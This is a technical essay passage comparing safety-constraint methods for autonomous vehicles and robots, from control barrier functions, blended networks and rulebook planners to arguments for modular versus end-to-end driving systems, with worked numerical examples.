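Here u is the command, and dh/dt is how fast h would change under that command. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) uses this version, with a constant rate k. The condition limits how quickly the safety margin can shrink, and the limit tightens as the margin gets smaller.

Suppose a robot is at position 8 on a line, with a wall at position 10, and its command u is its speed toward the wall. Then h = 10 − 8 = 2, and h falls at rate u. With k = 0.5, the condition is −u ≥ −0.5 × 2, so the speed can be at most 1. A commanded speed of 3 is reduced to 1, while a commanded speed of 0.7 is unchanged. At position 9 the limit is 0.5. If the planner keeps commanding 3, the distance to the wall after t seconds is 2e^(−0.5t), which is about 0.74 after two seconds and never reaches zero.

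A larger k makes the correction start later. With k = 2, the speed limit at position 8 would be 4, and a requested speed of 3 would pass unchanged until the robot was 1.5 units from the wall.

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), a review of the method, explains why this condition replaced earlier ones. Some older methods required that h never decrease, which would stop the robot from moving closer to the wall even from far away. The newer condition lets the robot approach the wall but not cross it. Under mild mathematical assumptions, any smooth enough controller that always satisfies the condition keeps the system in the safe set, provided the system starts there.

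Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, applied the idea to adaptive cruise control. The hard limit was a following gap of at least 1.8 seconds, or 36 meters at 20 m/s, which is close to the 40 meters that RSS gives. The chosen cruising speed was a soft goal that the optimizer could fall short of at a penalty. In simulation, a car that started 150 meters behind a slower vehicle reached its cruising speed of 22 m/s while it had room, then slowed to match the vehicle ahead.

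That first version sometimes braked and accelerated harder than passengers would find comfortable. Limiting the braking force alone doesn't fix this, because a car can keep a legal gap while closing too fast for gentle braking. The researchers therefore shrank the safe set to the states from which the permitted braking is sufficient, and the car began to brake earlier.

In their lane-keeping example, the car may drift at most 0.9 meters from the center of the lane, and its sideways acceleration may not exceed 0.3 g, or about 2.9 m/s². Stopping a sideways drift of 1 m/s then takes at least 0.17 meters. A car that is 0.8 meters off center and drifting outward at that speed is still within the 0.9-meter limit but cannot stop before crossing it. The barrier function subtracts the stopping distance from the remaining room, so this state counts as unsafe.

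### Blending with an output that is always allowed

Solving an optimization problem for every decision takes time. Constante Flores, Chen and Li (2025), in *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, replace it with a formula. They train one network, the task network, to give good answers, and a second one, the safe network, to give answers that satisfy every constraint. The final output is a mixture:

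output = (1 − m) × task output + m × safe output

If the task network's output already satisfies the constraints, m is 0. Otherwise, m is the smallest share that makes the mixture satisfy them. In the wall example, the task network outputs a speed of 3 and the limit is 1. Suppose the safe network outputs 0. The task output is 2 over the limit and the safe output is 1 under it, so m = 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3, and the mixture is 1.

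Mixing the task network's output with a safe output gives the same result as the barrier function in one dimension, but not in general. Suppose the task network outputs a forward speed of 3 and a sideways speed of 2, and the only limit is a maximum forward speed of 1. The smallest correction gives (1, 2). If the safe output is (0, 0), the mixture gives (1, 0.67), which reduces the sideways speed even though it needed no correction.

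In the version the researchers tested, the safe network only multiplies its input by a matrix. Before the system goes into use, an optimizer looks for a matrix whose outputs satisfy the constraints, with the largest possible margin, for every input in a known, bounded range. The constraints have to be linear, and every input must have an allowed output. Even then, there may be no single matrix that satisfies all the constraints across the whole range.

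The researchers tested the method on choosing bond portfolios and setting the output of power plants. It broke no constraints in any test. On the largest power grid, its answers were on average 0.99% worse than the best possible, compared with 11.54% for the safe network alone. It took 2.5 milliseconds per answer, while a commercial optimizer took 5.5. On the portfolio task, though, the optimizer was faster, at 0.2 milliseconds against 2.8.

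None of these tests involved driving, where obstacles would be a problem. Linear limits never leave a gap in the set of allowed outputs, but an obstacle that a car can pass on either side does. Mixing a left pass with a right pass can then steer the car into the obstacle, just as averaging steering commands can. Constante Flores and colleagues leave sets with such gaps to future work.

Blending controllers' commands guarantees very little by itself. Tatari (2026), in *A Hybrid End-to-End and Modular Control Architecture Toward Safe Vehicle Lateral Control*, mixed the steering commands of a learned controller and a model-based one in simulation, giving the learned controller a fixed share of about 92%. A final step clips the combined steering angle to 0.4 radians, the only hard constraint the mixture is certain to meet. If the learned controller steers hard in the wrong direction, the model-based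 controller's 8% share may be too small to correct the error.

### What the guarantees assume

Each of these methods comes with a guarantee, but the guarantees cover different things and rest on different assumptions:

| Method | Guarantee | Assumptions about sensing | Assumptions about dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersecting allowed sets | The action breaks no limit, as the modules calculate it | Each module detects what its limit is about | Each module correctly predicts what an action will lead to, and at least one action remains |
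| RSS following distance | The rear car doesn't hit the front car | The gap and both speeds are correct | The front car never brakes harder than b_f or reverses, and the rear car brakes at b_r or more after ρ |
| Rulebook | No candidate ranks above the chosen one | The scene used for scoring is correct | The predicted movements of all road users are correct |
| Control barrier function | The system stays in the safe set | The measured state is exact | The model is exact, the system starts in the safe set, and a permitted command always exists |
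| Blended networks | The output satisfies the linear constraints | The input is correct and within the range used to build the safe network | The constraints already describe correctly how the system moves |

Small errors can break a guarantee. If the RSS car measures the front car's speed as 22 m/s instead of 20, it calculates a minimum distance of 35.1 meters instead of 40.4. If the robot near the wall overestimates its distance to the wall by 0.3, the barrier function will let it creep toward a point 0.3 beyond the wall. The theorem also assumes that the controller corrects the speed continuously. A controller that set the speed to 1 at position 8 and held it for three seconds would drive the robot to position 11.

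Barrier functions have some built-in tolerance for noise. If noise pushes the system out of the safe set, h becomes negative and the condition then requires it to rise, so the controller steers back toward safety. This is useful for keeping a following distance, but it is of little use when the limit is a wall. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extends the theory to cases where the model of the system's movement is somewhat wrong.

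*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter with a full safety guarantee for disturbances up to a known size. It also presents a faster version that uses a learned approximation, but the guarantee doesn't cover that version.

Engineers can allow for errors by adding margins, such as by treating the wall as if it were at 9.7, but margins reduce the available room. A car 2 meters wide in the center of a lane 3 meters wide has 0.5 meters to spare on each side. It can satisfy a required clearance of 0.4 meters on both sides, but if a margin raises the requirement to 0.6 meters, no position satisfies it on both sides. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) shows more generally that two constraints a system can meet together may become incompatible once each has a margin for error.

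### When no action satisfies every limit

Suppose a car can't pass on the left because of an obstacle or on the right because of a cyclist, and can't brake because a truck is too close behind. If all three limits are hard, no action satisfies them all. Many safety proofs assume that such an action exists. *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026), which combines a barrier function with a requirement to reach a target, states that its optimization problem may have no solution and that its result holds only when one exists.

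The conflict can be real or can result from how the engineers wrote the constraint. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) illustrates both cases with a vehicle in a corridor. For a wall at distance g and a speed v toward it, a standard barrier condition requires braking of at least 2κv − κ²g, where κ is a tuning constant. At 3 m/s, with maximum braking of 1 m/s² and κ = 1, the vehicle needs 4.5 meters to stop. At a distance of 4.6 meters it can still stop in time, but the condition requires braking of 1.4 m/s², so the optimizer finds no solution. At 4 meters the vehicle cannot stop in time, however the condition is written.

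Finding such conflicts before the system goes into use is therefore useful. For systems with linear dynamics, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) calculate where all the limits can hold at once and identify the conflicts that no tuning can remove (*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*). *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) proves that upper and lower limits on certain quantities are always compatible, but the proof allows commands of any size, whereas real brakes have a maximum force.

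If a conflict arises while the vehicle is moving, a planner that uses a rulebook can still choose an action. Censi and colleagues use "no concept of infeasibility", since even when all the outcomes are terrible, some are less terrible than others. The planner finds the smallest violation of the top rule, then the smallest violation of the next rule that doesn't make the first one worse, and so on. This follows the ranking exactly, but it can require solving several hard optimization problems in a row for each decision.

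Solving a single optimization problem with a penalty added for each violation takes less computation. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner of this kind built at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck. The planner sorts its rules into safety, traffic law, comfort and efficiency, with penalty weights that run from 100 million down to 1. Only the physical limits on acceleration, steering and speed are hard constraints, so collision avoidance is a soft constraint with a very large weight.

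Large weights don't create a strict ranking. The penalty is the weight times the square of the violation, so a safety violation of 0.001 receives the same penalty as an efficiency violation of 10. Squaring also makes the penalty for small violations especially low. If breaking a limit by s brings a benefit of b·s and a penalty of ρ·s², where ρ is now the penalty weight, the best choice is s = b/(2ρ), which is never exactly zero. With a penalty of ρ·s instead, the best choice is exactly zero whenever ρ is larger than b. Hajieghrary and colleagues knew this but chose the squared penalty because it made their solver much more reliable.

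They tested the planner in simulation on 150 scenarios recorded from real traffic. It relaxed its collision constraint in about 2.5% of steps and its road-edge constraint in 4.9%. Relaxing the collision constraint means coming closer than the planned safety distance, not necessarily hitting anything. The simulator supplied the true positions of all road users, so the results don't include sensing errors. *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) notes more generally that such penalties ensure that the optimizer finds an answer, but not that the answer is safe.

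The third option is a fallback. The Torc planner brakes gently when its solver fails or returns an answer that isn't accurate enough, which happened in 163 of 28,131 decisions. A planner needs a fallback even when the limits don't conflict, because the solver can fail to find an action that satisfies them. The solver can also take too long. The Torc planner must make a decision every 100 milliseconds, but its slowest one took 5.74 seconds before the researchers added a time limit.

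A fallback only helps if it is still safe when the car needs it. Gentle braking can't prevent a collision if the car is already too close to an obstacle. The review by Ames and colleagues describes a method in which engineers choose an evasive maneuver in advance, such as braking hard or swerving, and define h(x) as the smallest clearance the vehicle would have if it began that maneuver now. Under some mathematical conditions, the maneuver is a permitted command everywhere in the safe set, so the feasible set is never empty there.

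This makes the vehicle more cautious, since it can only enter states from which that particular maneuver works. For example, a car whose planned maneuver is hard braking has to keep a full stopping distance even where it could easily swerve. The clearance also has to account for every hard limit at once. If it measures only the distance to the obstacle ahead, hard braking will look safe even when a truck is close behind.

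## The case for separate constraint modules

Separate modules require extra work, because engineers have to define an interface for each one and often label training data for it as well. Advocates of the modular approach expect four benefits in return: parts they can test alone, failures they can trace, rules they can change without retraining, and a safety argument built up from the parts. The safety argument is the most ambitious, because it is meant to establish failure rates too low to measure by driving.

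### Testing, tracing and changing one part

If a module's output has an agreed meaning, engineers can test the module without the rest of the car. They can run a distance module on recorded sensor data, choose many recordings from rainy nights, and compare its estimates with measured distances. Some modules need very little data. DAMN's tip-over module applies one formula to the vehicle's speed and shape, so a computer can check it over the whole range of speeds. A central decision module that only adds and compares numbers is also easy to test, because engineers can give it made-up signals that no test drive would produce.

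The same outputs help engineers trace a failure. Suppose a car clips the mirror of a parked truck, and its log contains every module's rating of every candidate path. If the clearance module rated the chosen path at −1, it was correct and the other modules outvoted it. If it rated the path at +0.6, engineers check the object list it received. The fault is probably in the detector if the truck is missing from the list, or in the clearance module if the truck's listed position is correct. Each finding requires a different repair. A network like ALVINN has no readable outputs to log between the camera image and the steering direction.

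Dividing a network into named parts doesn't solve this, because a part trained only on the final error can learn to do something other than its intended job. Glasmachers (2017) points out in *Limits of End-to-End Learning* that even checking whether a part does its intended job is difficult.

Tracing also needs a standard of correctness for each step. *The Critical Horizon* (2026), an analysis of multi-stage operations and long chains of reasoning, considers a learner that can read every step but gets a verdict only on the outcome. Its only evidence about whether a step was valid is the difference that step makes to outcomes. A distance module's output can be checked against the true distance, but a comfort vote of −0.2 has no true value that anyone can measure. Someone reading a log of such votes can therefore see how the decision came about but may not be able to tell which vote was wrong.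 Sometimes no vote is wrong, as when the duplicate progress module made the car pass instead of braking even though every module had voted as designed.

Changing a rule can be as simple as editing one number. In the RSS example, a new value for the front car's maximum braking shortened the minimum gap by about 8 meters without any retraining. The researchers who trained rescue boats could likewise add right-of-way rules after training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's 2016 Mobileye paper, *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, allows each module to be learned or hand-engineered, depending on which works better, so a designer can keep the rules that change often in ordinary code. A model that learned its following distance from human drivers has no single number to edit. Engineers would usually have to collect new examples, retrain it, and test everything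 again, since retraining can alter other behavior.

A modular system also needs new tests after a change, but hard limits make the change's effect easier to predict. Making a hard limit stricter only removes candidate actions, so it can't make the car break another limit, though it may leave the car with no permitted action.

### Failure rates too low to measure

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua start with how many examples it takes to test a whole system. Let ε be the highest acceptable failure rate, measured as a fraction of the situations the system meets. A system that fails at rate 2ε first fails after 1/(2ε) examples on average, and it has about an 82% chance of getting through a test of only 0.1/ε examples without failing. A system that just meets the standard has about a 90% chance, so the test barely distinguishes the two. A useful test needs on the order of 1/ε examples. If ε is one in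 a billion, that means billions of examples, and they expect training to need several orders of magnitude more.

The number can be much smaller if a failure requires several things to go wrong together. Suppose a car hits another vehicle only if the vehicle is in a dangerous position and the detector misses it. Call the miss z₁ and the dangerous position z₂. The probability of the failure g is then

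P(g) = P(z₂) · P(z₁ | z₂)

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that the detector misses dangerous vehicles no more often than vehicles in general, so that P(z₁ | z₂) ≤ P(z₁). They find this reasonable because a vehicle in a dangerous position is usually close and easy to see, and because unusual vehicles turn up more often at the side of the road than directly ahead. Under this assumption, if one example in 1,000 contains a vehicle in a dangerous position and the detector misses a vehicle in one example in 100,000, the failure rate is at most one in 100 million, and engineers only have to measure the two larger rates to establish this bound.

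A second detector that uses radar adds another factor. In general, let z₁ to z_T stand for the failures of T components, and suppose the car is in trouble only if all of them fail at once. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call a failure *c-approximately independent* of the earlier ones if the earlier ones make it at most c times as likely:

P(z_t | z₁, …, z_{t−1}) ≤ c · P(z_t)

If the failures are fully independent, c is 1. The probability that all the components fail is a product of such conditional probabilities, so

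P(all fail) = P(z₁) · P(z₂ | z₁) · … · P(z_T | z₁, …, z_{T−1}) ≤ c^T · P(z₁) · P(z₂) · … · P(z_T)

If three components each fail once in a million examples and c = 1.1, the bound is 1.1³ × 10⁻¹⁸, or about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

Testing the components separately is also practical. If a component passes m random tests without a failure, then with probability at least 1 − δ, its failure rate is at most 4 · ln(1/δ)/m. With δ set to 0.05/3, engineers can be 95% confident that all three components have failure rates below one in a million if each passes about 16.4 million tests without a failure. The same examples can test all three components. To show a rate of 10⁻¹⁸ by testing the whole system, engineers would need on the order of 10¹⁸ examples.

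### What the bound takes for granted

This argument depends mostly on the value of c. Suppose that in 1% of the cases where the first component fails, the cause, such as heavy snow, makes all three components fail. The joint failure rate is then at least 1% of one in a million, or 10⁻⁸. That is billions of times higher than the bound with c = 1.1, even though each component still fails only once in a million examples and passes its own test.

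Engineers can't confirm a low c with the same 16.4 million examples. To show that the second component fails at most 1.1 times in a million *when the first has failed*, they would need millions of failures of the first. Finding each one takes a million examples, so they would need trillions of examples in total. They could deliberately collect failures of the first component, but that sample would reflect the causes they already knew about. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call independence a prior assumption. It replaces the missing data, and whether real modules satisfy it is an empirical question.

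Dividing a system into parts makes their failure rates multiply only if the parts are redundant, so that one working part is enough to prevent an accident. In an ordinary pipeline, perception, prediction and planning all have to work, so their failure rates add up. Three stages that each fail once in a million examples can give a total failure rate of three in a million. Two constraint modules with hard limits are redundant if either can veto a path toward an obstacle. If the modules send soft signals instead, other signals can outweigh the one from the module that detects the obstacle, so an accident no longer requires both modules to fail.

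The bound for the complete system also has a term for accidents that happen although every module worked. If gⱼ is the failure of module j, and all k modules work at the same time at least half the time, then

P(system fails) ≤ 2 · [P(g₁) + … + P(g_k)] + P(system fails | every module worked)

With twenty modules at 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ each, the first term is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the total depends almost entirely on the last term. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a sudden tire explosion as an example of what that term covers, and assume such events are rare enough to make it nearly zero.

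Besides bad luck, the last term includes cases where a car passes on the left because the weights let progress and comfort outweigh a correct warning, and cases where it meets a danger for which nobody built a module. Testing the modules one by one can't reduce this term, and measuring it takes whole-system tests, which again require on the order of 1/ε examples. Engineers can rule out part of it by proof, because a central decision module that enforces hard limits can be a short program, and they can verify that it never selects a vetoed action. But they can't prove in the same way that their list of modules is complete.

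The argument depends on engineers being able to identify and count each part's failures, but the parts don't have to be trained separately. The same bound could in principle apply to a jointly trained network with readable outputs. A low c would be harder to justify for that network, though, because outputs that share early layers can fail on the same inputs.

### Training with intermediate answers

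Another argument for modules is that some tasks are very hard to learn from final answers alone. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, built a small task to show this, called a parity problem. Each 28-by-28-pixel image contained one straight line and was labeled +1 if the line sloped upward and −1 if it sloped downward. The network saw k images at once and had to give the product of their labels, which is +1 if the number of downward lines is even and −1 if it is odd.

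The first part of the system scored each image separately, and the second combined the scores into one answer. The researchers trained the end-to-end version for 20,000 steps, using only errors in the final answer. They trained the decomposed version for 2,500 steps, also using errors in labelling individual images. The decomposed version quickly reached a good solution for every number of images they tried. The end-to-end version learned the task with one or two images but made no progress with three or more.

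A simple calculation shows why a third image can make such a difference. Suppose the first part of the network has begun to learn and labels 55% of images correctly. If the second part multiplies these guesses, the final answer is right with probability

½ · [1 + (2 · 0.55 − 1)^k] = ½ · (1 + 0.1^k)

That is 55% for one image, 50.5% for two and 50.05% for three. Each extra image makes the gain over 50% from the same progress ten times smaller. If each image has its own label, the comparison stays at 55% against 50%, however many images there are.

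Gradient-based training adjusts the weights by estimating which small changes would reduce the error. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved, for an idealized version of the task, that the part of the gradient carrying information about the right labels shrinks exponentially with k. They also estimated signal and noise in the real network at the start of training. With three or more images, the signal was so weak that random variation between examples, together with rounding error, could hide it completely. They therefore attributed the trouble to gradients that didn't point anywhere useful. Researchers who ran an earlier, similar experiment had blamed local minima, which are poor solutions that no small change improves.

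*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) gives a formal result for a related parity problem, in which the answer depends on a hidden half of the d input bits. With labels for the intermediate results, the number of training updates needed grows only polynomially with d, whereas without them a simple sequence model needs exponentially many to do noticeably better than guessing.

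Parity is an extreme case, since getting one image right is worthless unless the network also gets the others right. In driving, a slightly better estimate of where the road goes usually improves steering slightly right away, and ALVINN learned to follow roads in minutes from steering directions alone. The experiment also trained both parts of the decomposed version on the same task, adding only labels between them. It therefore supports readable interfaces with their own training errors, like the added penalty for map errors, but it doesn't show that engineers should train the parts separately.

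Glasmachers tested separate training. Each module in the first experiment had only 94 weights and a bottleneck of four units, through which it had to pass on which of ten inputs it had received. A single module learned this easily, but when Glasmachers stacked the modules and trained them together, each additional one multiplied the training effort by about ten. With five modules, eight out of ten runs failed to solve the task within a billion gradient computations.

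The second experiment put these modules on top of a network that recognized handwritten digits with about 99.3% accuracy on its own. With two modules, only three out of ten runs learned to recognize all ten digits, and with four modules, none did. Starting from well-trained image filters didn't help.

In a third experiment, a simulated robot had to plan five moves on a small grid. One module, the model, learned how moves change the robot's position, and another, the planner, learned to choose moves. Each learned perfectly when the other was already in place. When they learned together, the robot succeeded in 47 out of 100 runs. In the other 53, it just turned on the spot, which avoided penalties but never reached the goal. The planner needed a good model of the grid to choose moves well, but the model depended on the planner's exploration to learn the grid. Training the model first, on random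 moves, solved the problem.

Glasmachers calls these examples "somewhat contrived" and doesn't claim to have a general replacement for end-to-end training. The bottleneck modules also lacked shortcut connections, which carry signals around a layer and make deep networks easier to train. The experiments show that joint training can fail where separate training succeeds, but not how often this happens in practical systems.

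### Counting examples for step-by-step reasoning

Since 2025, researchers have worked out much more exactly how many examples intermediate answers can save, though for the step-by-step reasoning that language models do, not for driving. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that must discover an unknown rule. The rule reads a string of symbols and adds one symbol at the end. Applying it T times gives a chain of steps, and the last symbol is the answer. The learner sees either the whole chain for each training example or only the answer.

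The comparison depends on how varied the possible rules are. A standard measure of this is the VC dimension D, the largest number of inputs for which the possible rules can produce every combination of yes and no answers. Joshi and colleagues show that, for some sets of rules, a learner that sees only the final answer of each T-step chain needs a number of examples proportional to D · T. With D = 10 and T = 100, any learner with fewer than 500 examples can face a rule on which it will probably be wrong at least a quarter of the time. If the learner sees every step, each chain provides T examples of the same rule instead of one, and the number of chains needed grows only with D · log T.

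*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, April 2026) removed the remaining dependence on T for learners that see every step. It also showed that, for learners that see only answers, the number of examples needed can grow with T at almost any rate from none to linear, depending on the set of rules. Its bound for learners that see every step could still be far from optimal in other respects. Li then found a method that needs as few examples as possible but takes far too much computation to be practical. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, November 2026) matched that result for rules with two symbols, using a simple and efficient method that trains several predictors on random resamples of the data and lets them vote on each step. For chains of 1,000 steps and 95% confidence, 16 predictors are enough.

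Transformers, the networks behind most language models, follow nearly the same pattern. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) analyzes a simplified Transformer that learns from complete chains. The number of examples it needs grows with L · W · log(N · W), where L is the number of layers, W the number of weights and N the combined length of the input and the chain. For a network with a billion weights, increasing N from 1,000 to a million symbols raises this number by only a quarter. This growth fits the results of Hanneke and colleagues, because a Transformer that reads longer inputs can also represent more varied rules.

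Intermediate answers can save computing time too. One simple rule weights each of the last d symbols and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold. Joshi and colleagues show that a learner can find such a rule efficiently if it sees every step. No efficient method can find it from final answers alone, assuming that certain standard cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe. In *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*, Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026) found a similar gap for rules that choose symbols at random, as language models do. The learner needs roughly d examples for chains of d² steps if it sees every step, and roughly d² examples if it sees only the last.

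These comparisons count examples, but someone also has to supply the labels. Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, count both for a process in which each new state depends only on the previous state and the next input. Here d measures how varied the possible rules are, as the VC dimension does, and the table shows the worst case for a fixed error rate:

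| What the learner gets labels for | Examples | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | About d | About d · T |
| The final state only | About d · T | About d · T |
| Steps that the learner selects | d times a factor that grows more slowly than any power of T | The same |

Labeling every step therefore reduces the number of examples needed, but not the number of labels. The third method reduces both by splitting long problems into short ones, learning those, and combining the solutions. It labels only the points where it splits a problem. For a modular system, this suggests that a few well-placed interfaces could be more useful than labels on every step. However, Rajaraman and colleagues assume a process without randomness and a learner that can query the state at any point.

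A driving system also differs from all of these settings because its modules do different jobs. The reduction in examples comes from using one rule at every step, so that the learner gets information about that rule from every step. Joshi and colleagues note that if each step has its own rule, the number of examples has to grow linearly with T even when the learner sees every step. A pipeline with a detector, a predictor and a planner is closer to this case. Constraint modules don't form a chain, since they rate the same candidates in parallel.

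### When the final answer is easier to learn

Intermediate answers don't always help. If there are only N possible rules, the standard guarantee requires a number of examples proportional to log N, regardless of the number of steps, T, or whether the learner sees them. Joshi and colleagues also identify a broader group of rule sets for which learning from final answers alone requires a number of examples that grows at most with log T. These sets have a finite Littlestone dimension, which means that a learner predicting one answer at a time can keep its total number of mistakes below a fixed limit.

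In some cases the final answer is far easier to learn than the steps. Doron-Arad and colleagues describe a process whose first symbol can follow arbitrarily complicated probabilities, while every later symbol is 0. Learning the first step may require any number of examples, but predicting the answer after two or more steps requires none. Hanneke and colleagues construct a set of rules for which the answer after any even number of steps is known without training, but no amount of data is enough to learn the answer after an odd number, even if the learner sees every step.

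A learner that sees the steps can ignore them, so extra labels never increase the number of examples it needs. A design that *requires* each step to be right can need more examples. A modular self-driving car may need a detector that tells a deer from a large dog before the planner can act, while an end-to-end model only has to learn to brake for both.

Studies of language models disagree about how much step-by-step feedback helps in practice. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared models trained to judge solutions to mathematics problems, some using verdicts on each step and others using only a verdict on the whole solution. A larger model supplied the verdicts. When each model picked the best of 500 solutions, those trained on individual steps did better at every amount of training data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) argues from theory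 that feedback on outcomes has no built-in statistical disadvantage if the training data cover the relevant situations well enough. For driving, that condition is hardest to meet in rare and dangerous situations.

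## The case for end-to-end learning

Advocates of end-to-end driving agree that modular systems are easier to debug, but argue that dividing the task into modules limits how well a car can ever drive. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, argued this in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025) and in two talks in February and June 2026, both called *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026). Wayve, a London company that supplies driving software to carmakers, has made much the same case since 2017.

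### Values that are hard to write down

Suppose a car moving at 20 m/s has 100 meters in which to stop. It can brake at 2 m/s² right away, or keep its speed for 50 meters and then brake at 4 m/s². Both are safe, so a hard safety limit can't determine which is better. Braking early wastes time and braking late is uncomfortable. The best compromise changes with the speed and the situation. Elluswamy says Tesla gave up its modular system partly because its engineers couldn't express such preferences well in code.

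Elluswamy's main example is a Tesla on a two-way road that comes to a large puddle and can avoid it only by crossing into the oncoming lane. A rule against entering that lane conflicts with a rule against driving through puddles. The right choice also depends on whether a car is coming and whether the Tesla can see far enough to know. In this case, the road ahead was clear for a long way, and the car went around. Elluswamy calls this a "tiny trolley problem", after the philosophical puzzle about choosing between two harms. In a post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy adds that cars face such choices constantly and can learn what people value from how people drive.

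A cost function can represent the puddle. If it assigns 2 units to driving through the puddle and 100,000 to a head-on collision, crossing into the oncoming lane is better whenever the chance of a collision is below 1 in 50,000. But an engineer would need to set a cost for every depth of puddle at every speed, set a higher one if a pedestrian is standing next to it, and find a way to estimate the chance of a collision from the length of visible road. A network can instead learn the trade-off from thousands of drivers who met puddles of different sizes with different views ahead.

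Elluswamy concludes that a car can't decide such cases with independent rules. That is true if each rule uses only one feature of the scene. A constraint module, however, can use all the sensor information, so a module that gives the oncoming lane a bad rating could make that rating less severe when the car can see far ahead. Engineers can also have a network learn the ratings, as Zeng and colleagues did with their cost maps. The puddle example is therefore a good argument for learning the trade-offs from data, but a weaker one for removing the readable ratings.

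The way people drive also differs from what they value, since many speed and follow too closely. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) write in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* that developers deal with this by first training the network to imitate good drivers. The developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the network tries out actions and gets a reward for good results, such as larger safety margins, smoother driving and fewer interventions by the human supervisor.

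Somebody has to choose those rewards, so part of the problem of codifying values remains. In answer to an audience question at the February talk, Elluswamy said that Tesla penalizes collisions in its simulator, and that either a model or an explicit collision check can supply the penalty. Writing a reward is still easier than writing a driving rule, because a reward only has to score what happened, without specifying how the car should have driven.

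### Where one module ends and the next begins

Elluswamy argues that perception and prediction are too closely connected to separate cleanly. In one of Tesla's videos, a car waits for chickens to cross the road, including a straggler. In another, a car finds geese standing in its way, backs up and drives around them. The two cases differ partly in how the birds' legs move. Elluswamy says a modular system would need a "chicken leg detector" and then a model of what each leg movement means.

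A more serious example involves a car that skidded on a highway, hit a barrier and bounced back toward the Tesla's lane. The Tesla was braking at about 4 m/s² before the other car reached the barrier. At that moment the other car was moving *away* from the Tesla's path, so a prediction module that simply extended its motion would have found no danger. The warning sign was that it was turning too fast for a normal lane change. A modular system could use that sign too, but only if its engineers had thought to include the turning rate in what perception passes on. (Tesla chose these videos, so they show what its system can do but not how often it does it.)

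Interfaces also take work to maintain. Vijay Badrinarayanan, Wayve's vice president of AI, points out in Datagen's *Solving Autonomous Driving at Scale* that when one team changes its module, engineers have to rework the interfaces around it. Perception also has no clear way to pass on its uncertainty. If a detector assigns a shape a 60% chance of being a pedestrian and a 40% chance of being a signpost, it can report both possibilities. But ten such shapes make 1,024 possible scenes, and the planner can't evaluate each one separately. Elluswamy said in June 2026 that passing probabilities between modules is technically possible but doesn't work very well in practice.

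Joint training avoids having to define the interface by hand, because the early layers learn to extract whatever the later ones need.

### What a box leaves out

An interface chosen by hand can also discard information that the planner needs. For a pedestrian standing at the curb, the perception module might pass on only a box with the label "pedestrian", a position, a size and a speed of zero. The camera image also showed whether the person was leaning toward the road and watching for a gap, or facing away and looking at a phone. The box is the same in both cases, so the planner can't treat them differently.

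Suppose 10% of people standing at the curb step out. Slowing down early costs 1 unit of delay, and having to brake hard for someone who steps out costs 20. With made-up but consistent numbers, the average costs are:

| Pedestrian | Share of cases | Chance of stepping out | Cost of slowing early | Cost of keeping speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning toward the road, watching for a gap | 20% | 46% | 1 | 9.2 |
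| Facing away, looking at a phone | 80% | 1% | 1 | 0.2 |
| Unknown posture | 100% | 10% | 1 | 2 |

A planner that receives only the box does best by slowing down for everyone, with an average loss of 1. A planner that also receives the posture slows down only for the first group, and its average loss is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. Improving the first planner cannot close this gap, because that planner never receives the posture.

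Suppose perception extracts a message m = g(x) from the sensor information x. Any decision h(m) is also a function of x, h(g(x)), so the best function of x is at least as good as the best function of m. It is strictly better whenever g gives the same message for two scenes that require different actions.

Engineers could add fields for a person's posture, their gaze and whether they are holding a child's hand. Each field helps, but somebody has to think of it first. A network can instead learn what to record about each object. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes a design in which each object has a list of numbers whose meaning the network learns during training. For a pedestrian, these numbers might include the positions of the head, arms and legs. The system still divides the scene into objects that an engineer can count.

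The mathematical result assumes that training finds the best function, which it may not do with limited data. A narrow interface also keeps out irrelevant information. Elluswamy gives the example of a network that learns to brake because tree branches are shaking. A planner that receives only boxes can't make that mistake because it gets no information about the branches. Whether an interface helps or hurts depends on how much of what it discards is useful, and on whether there is enough data to learn which information matters.

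Ratings from constraint modules can lose information in the same way. In the first version of DAMN, for example, a vote combined how likely a problem was with how severe it would be.

### More data instead of more rules

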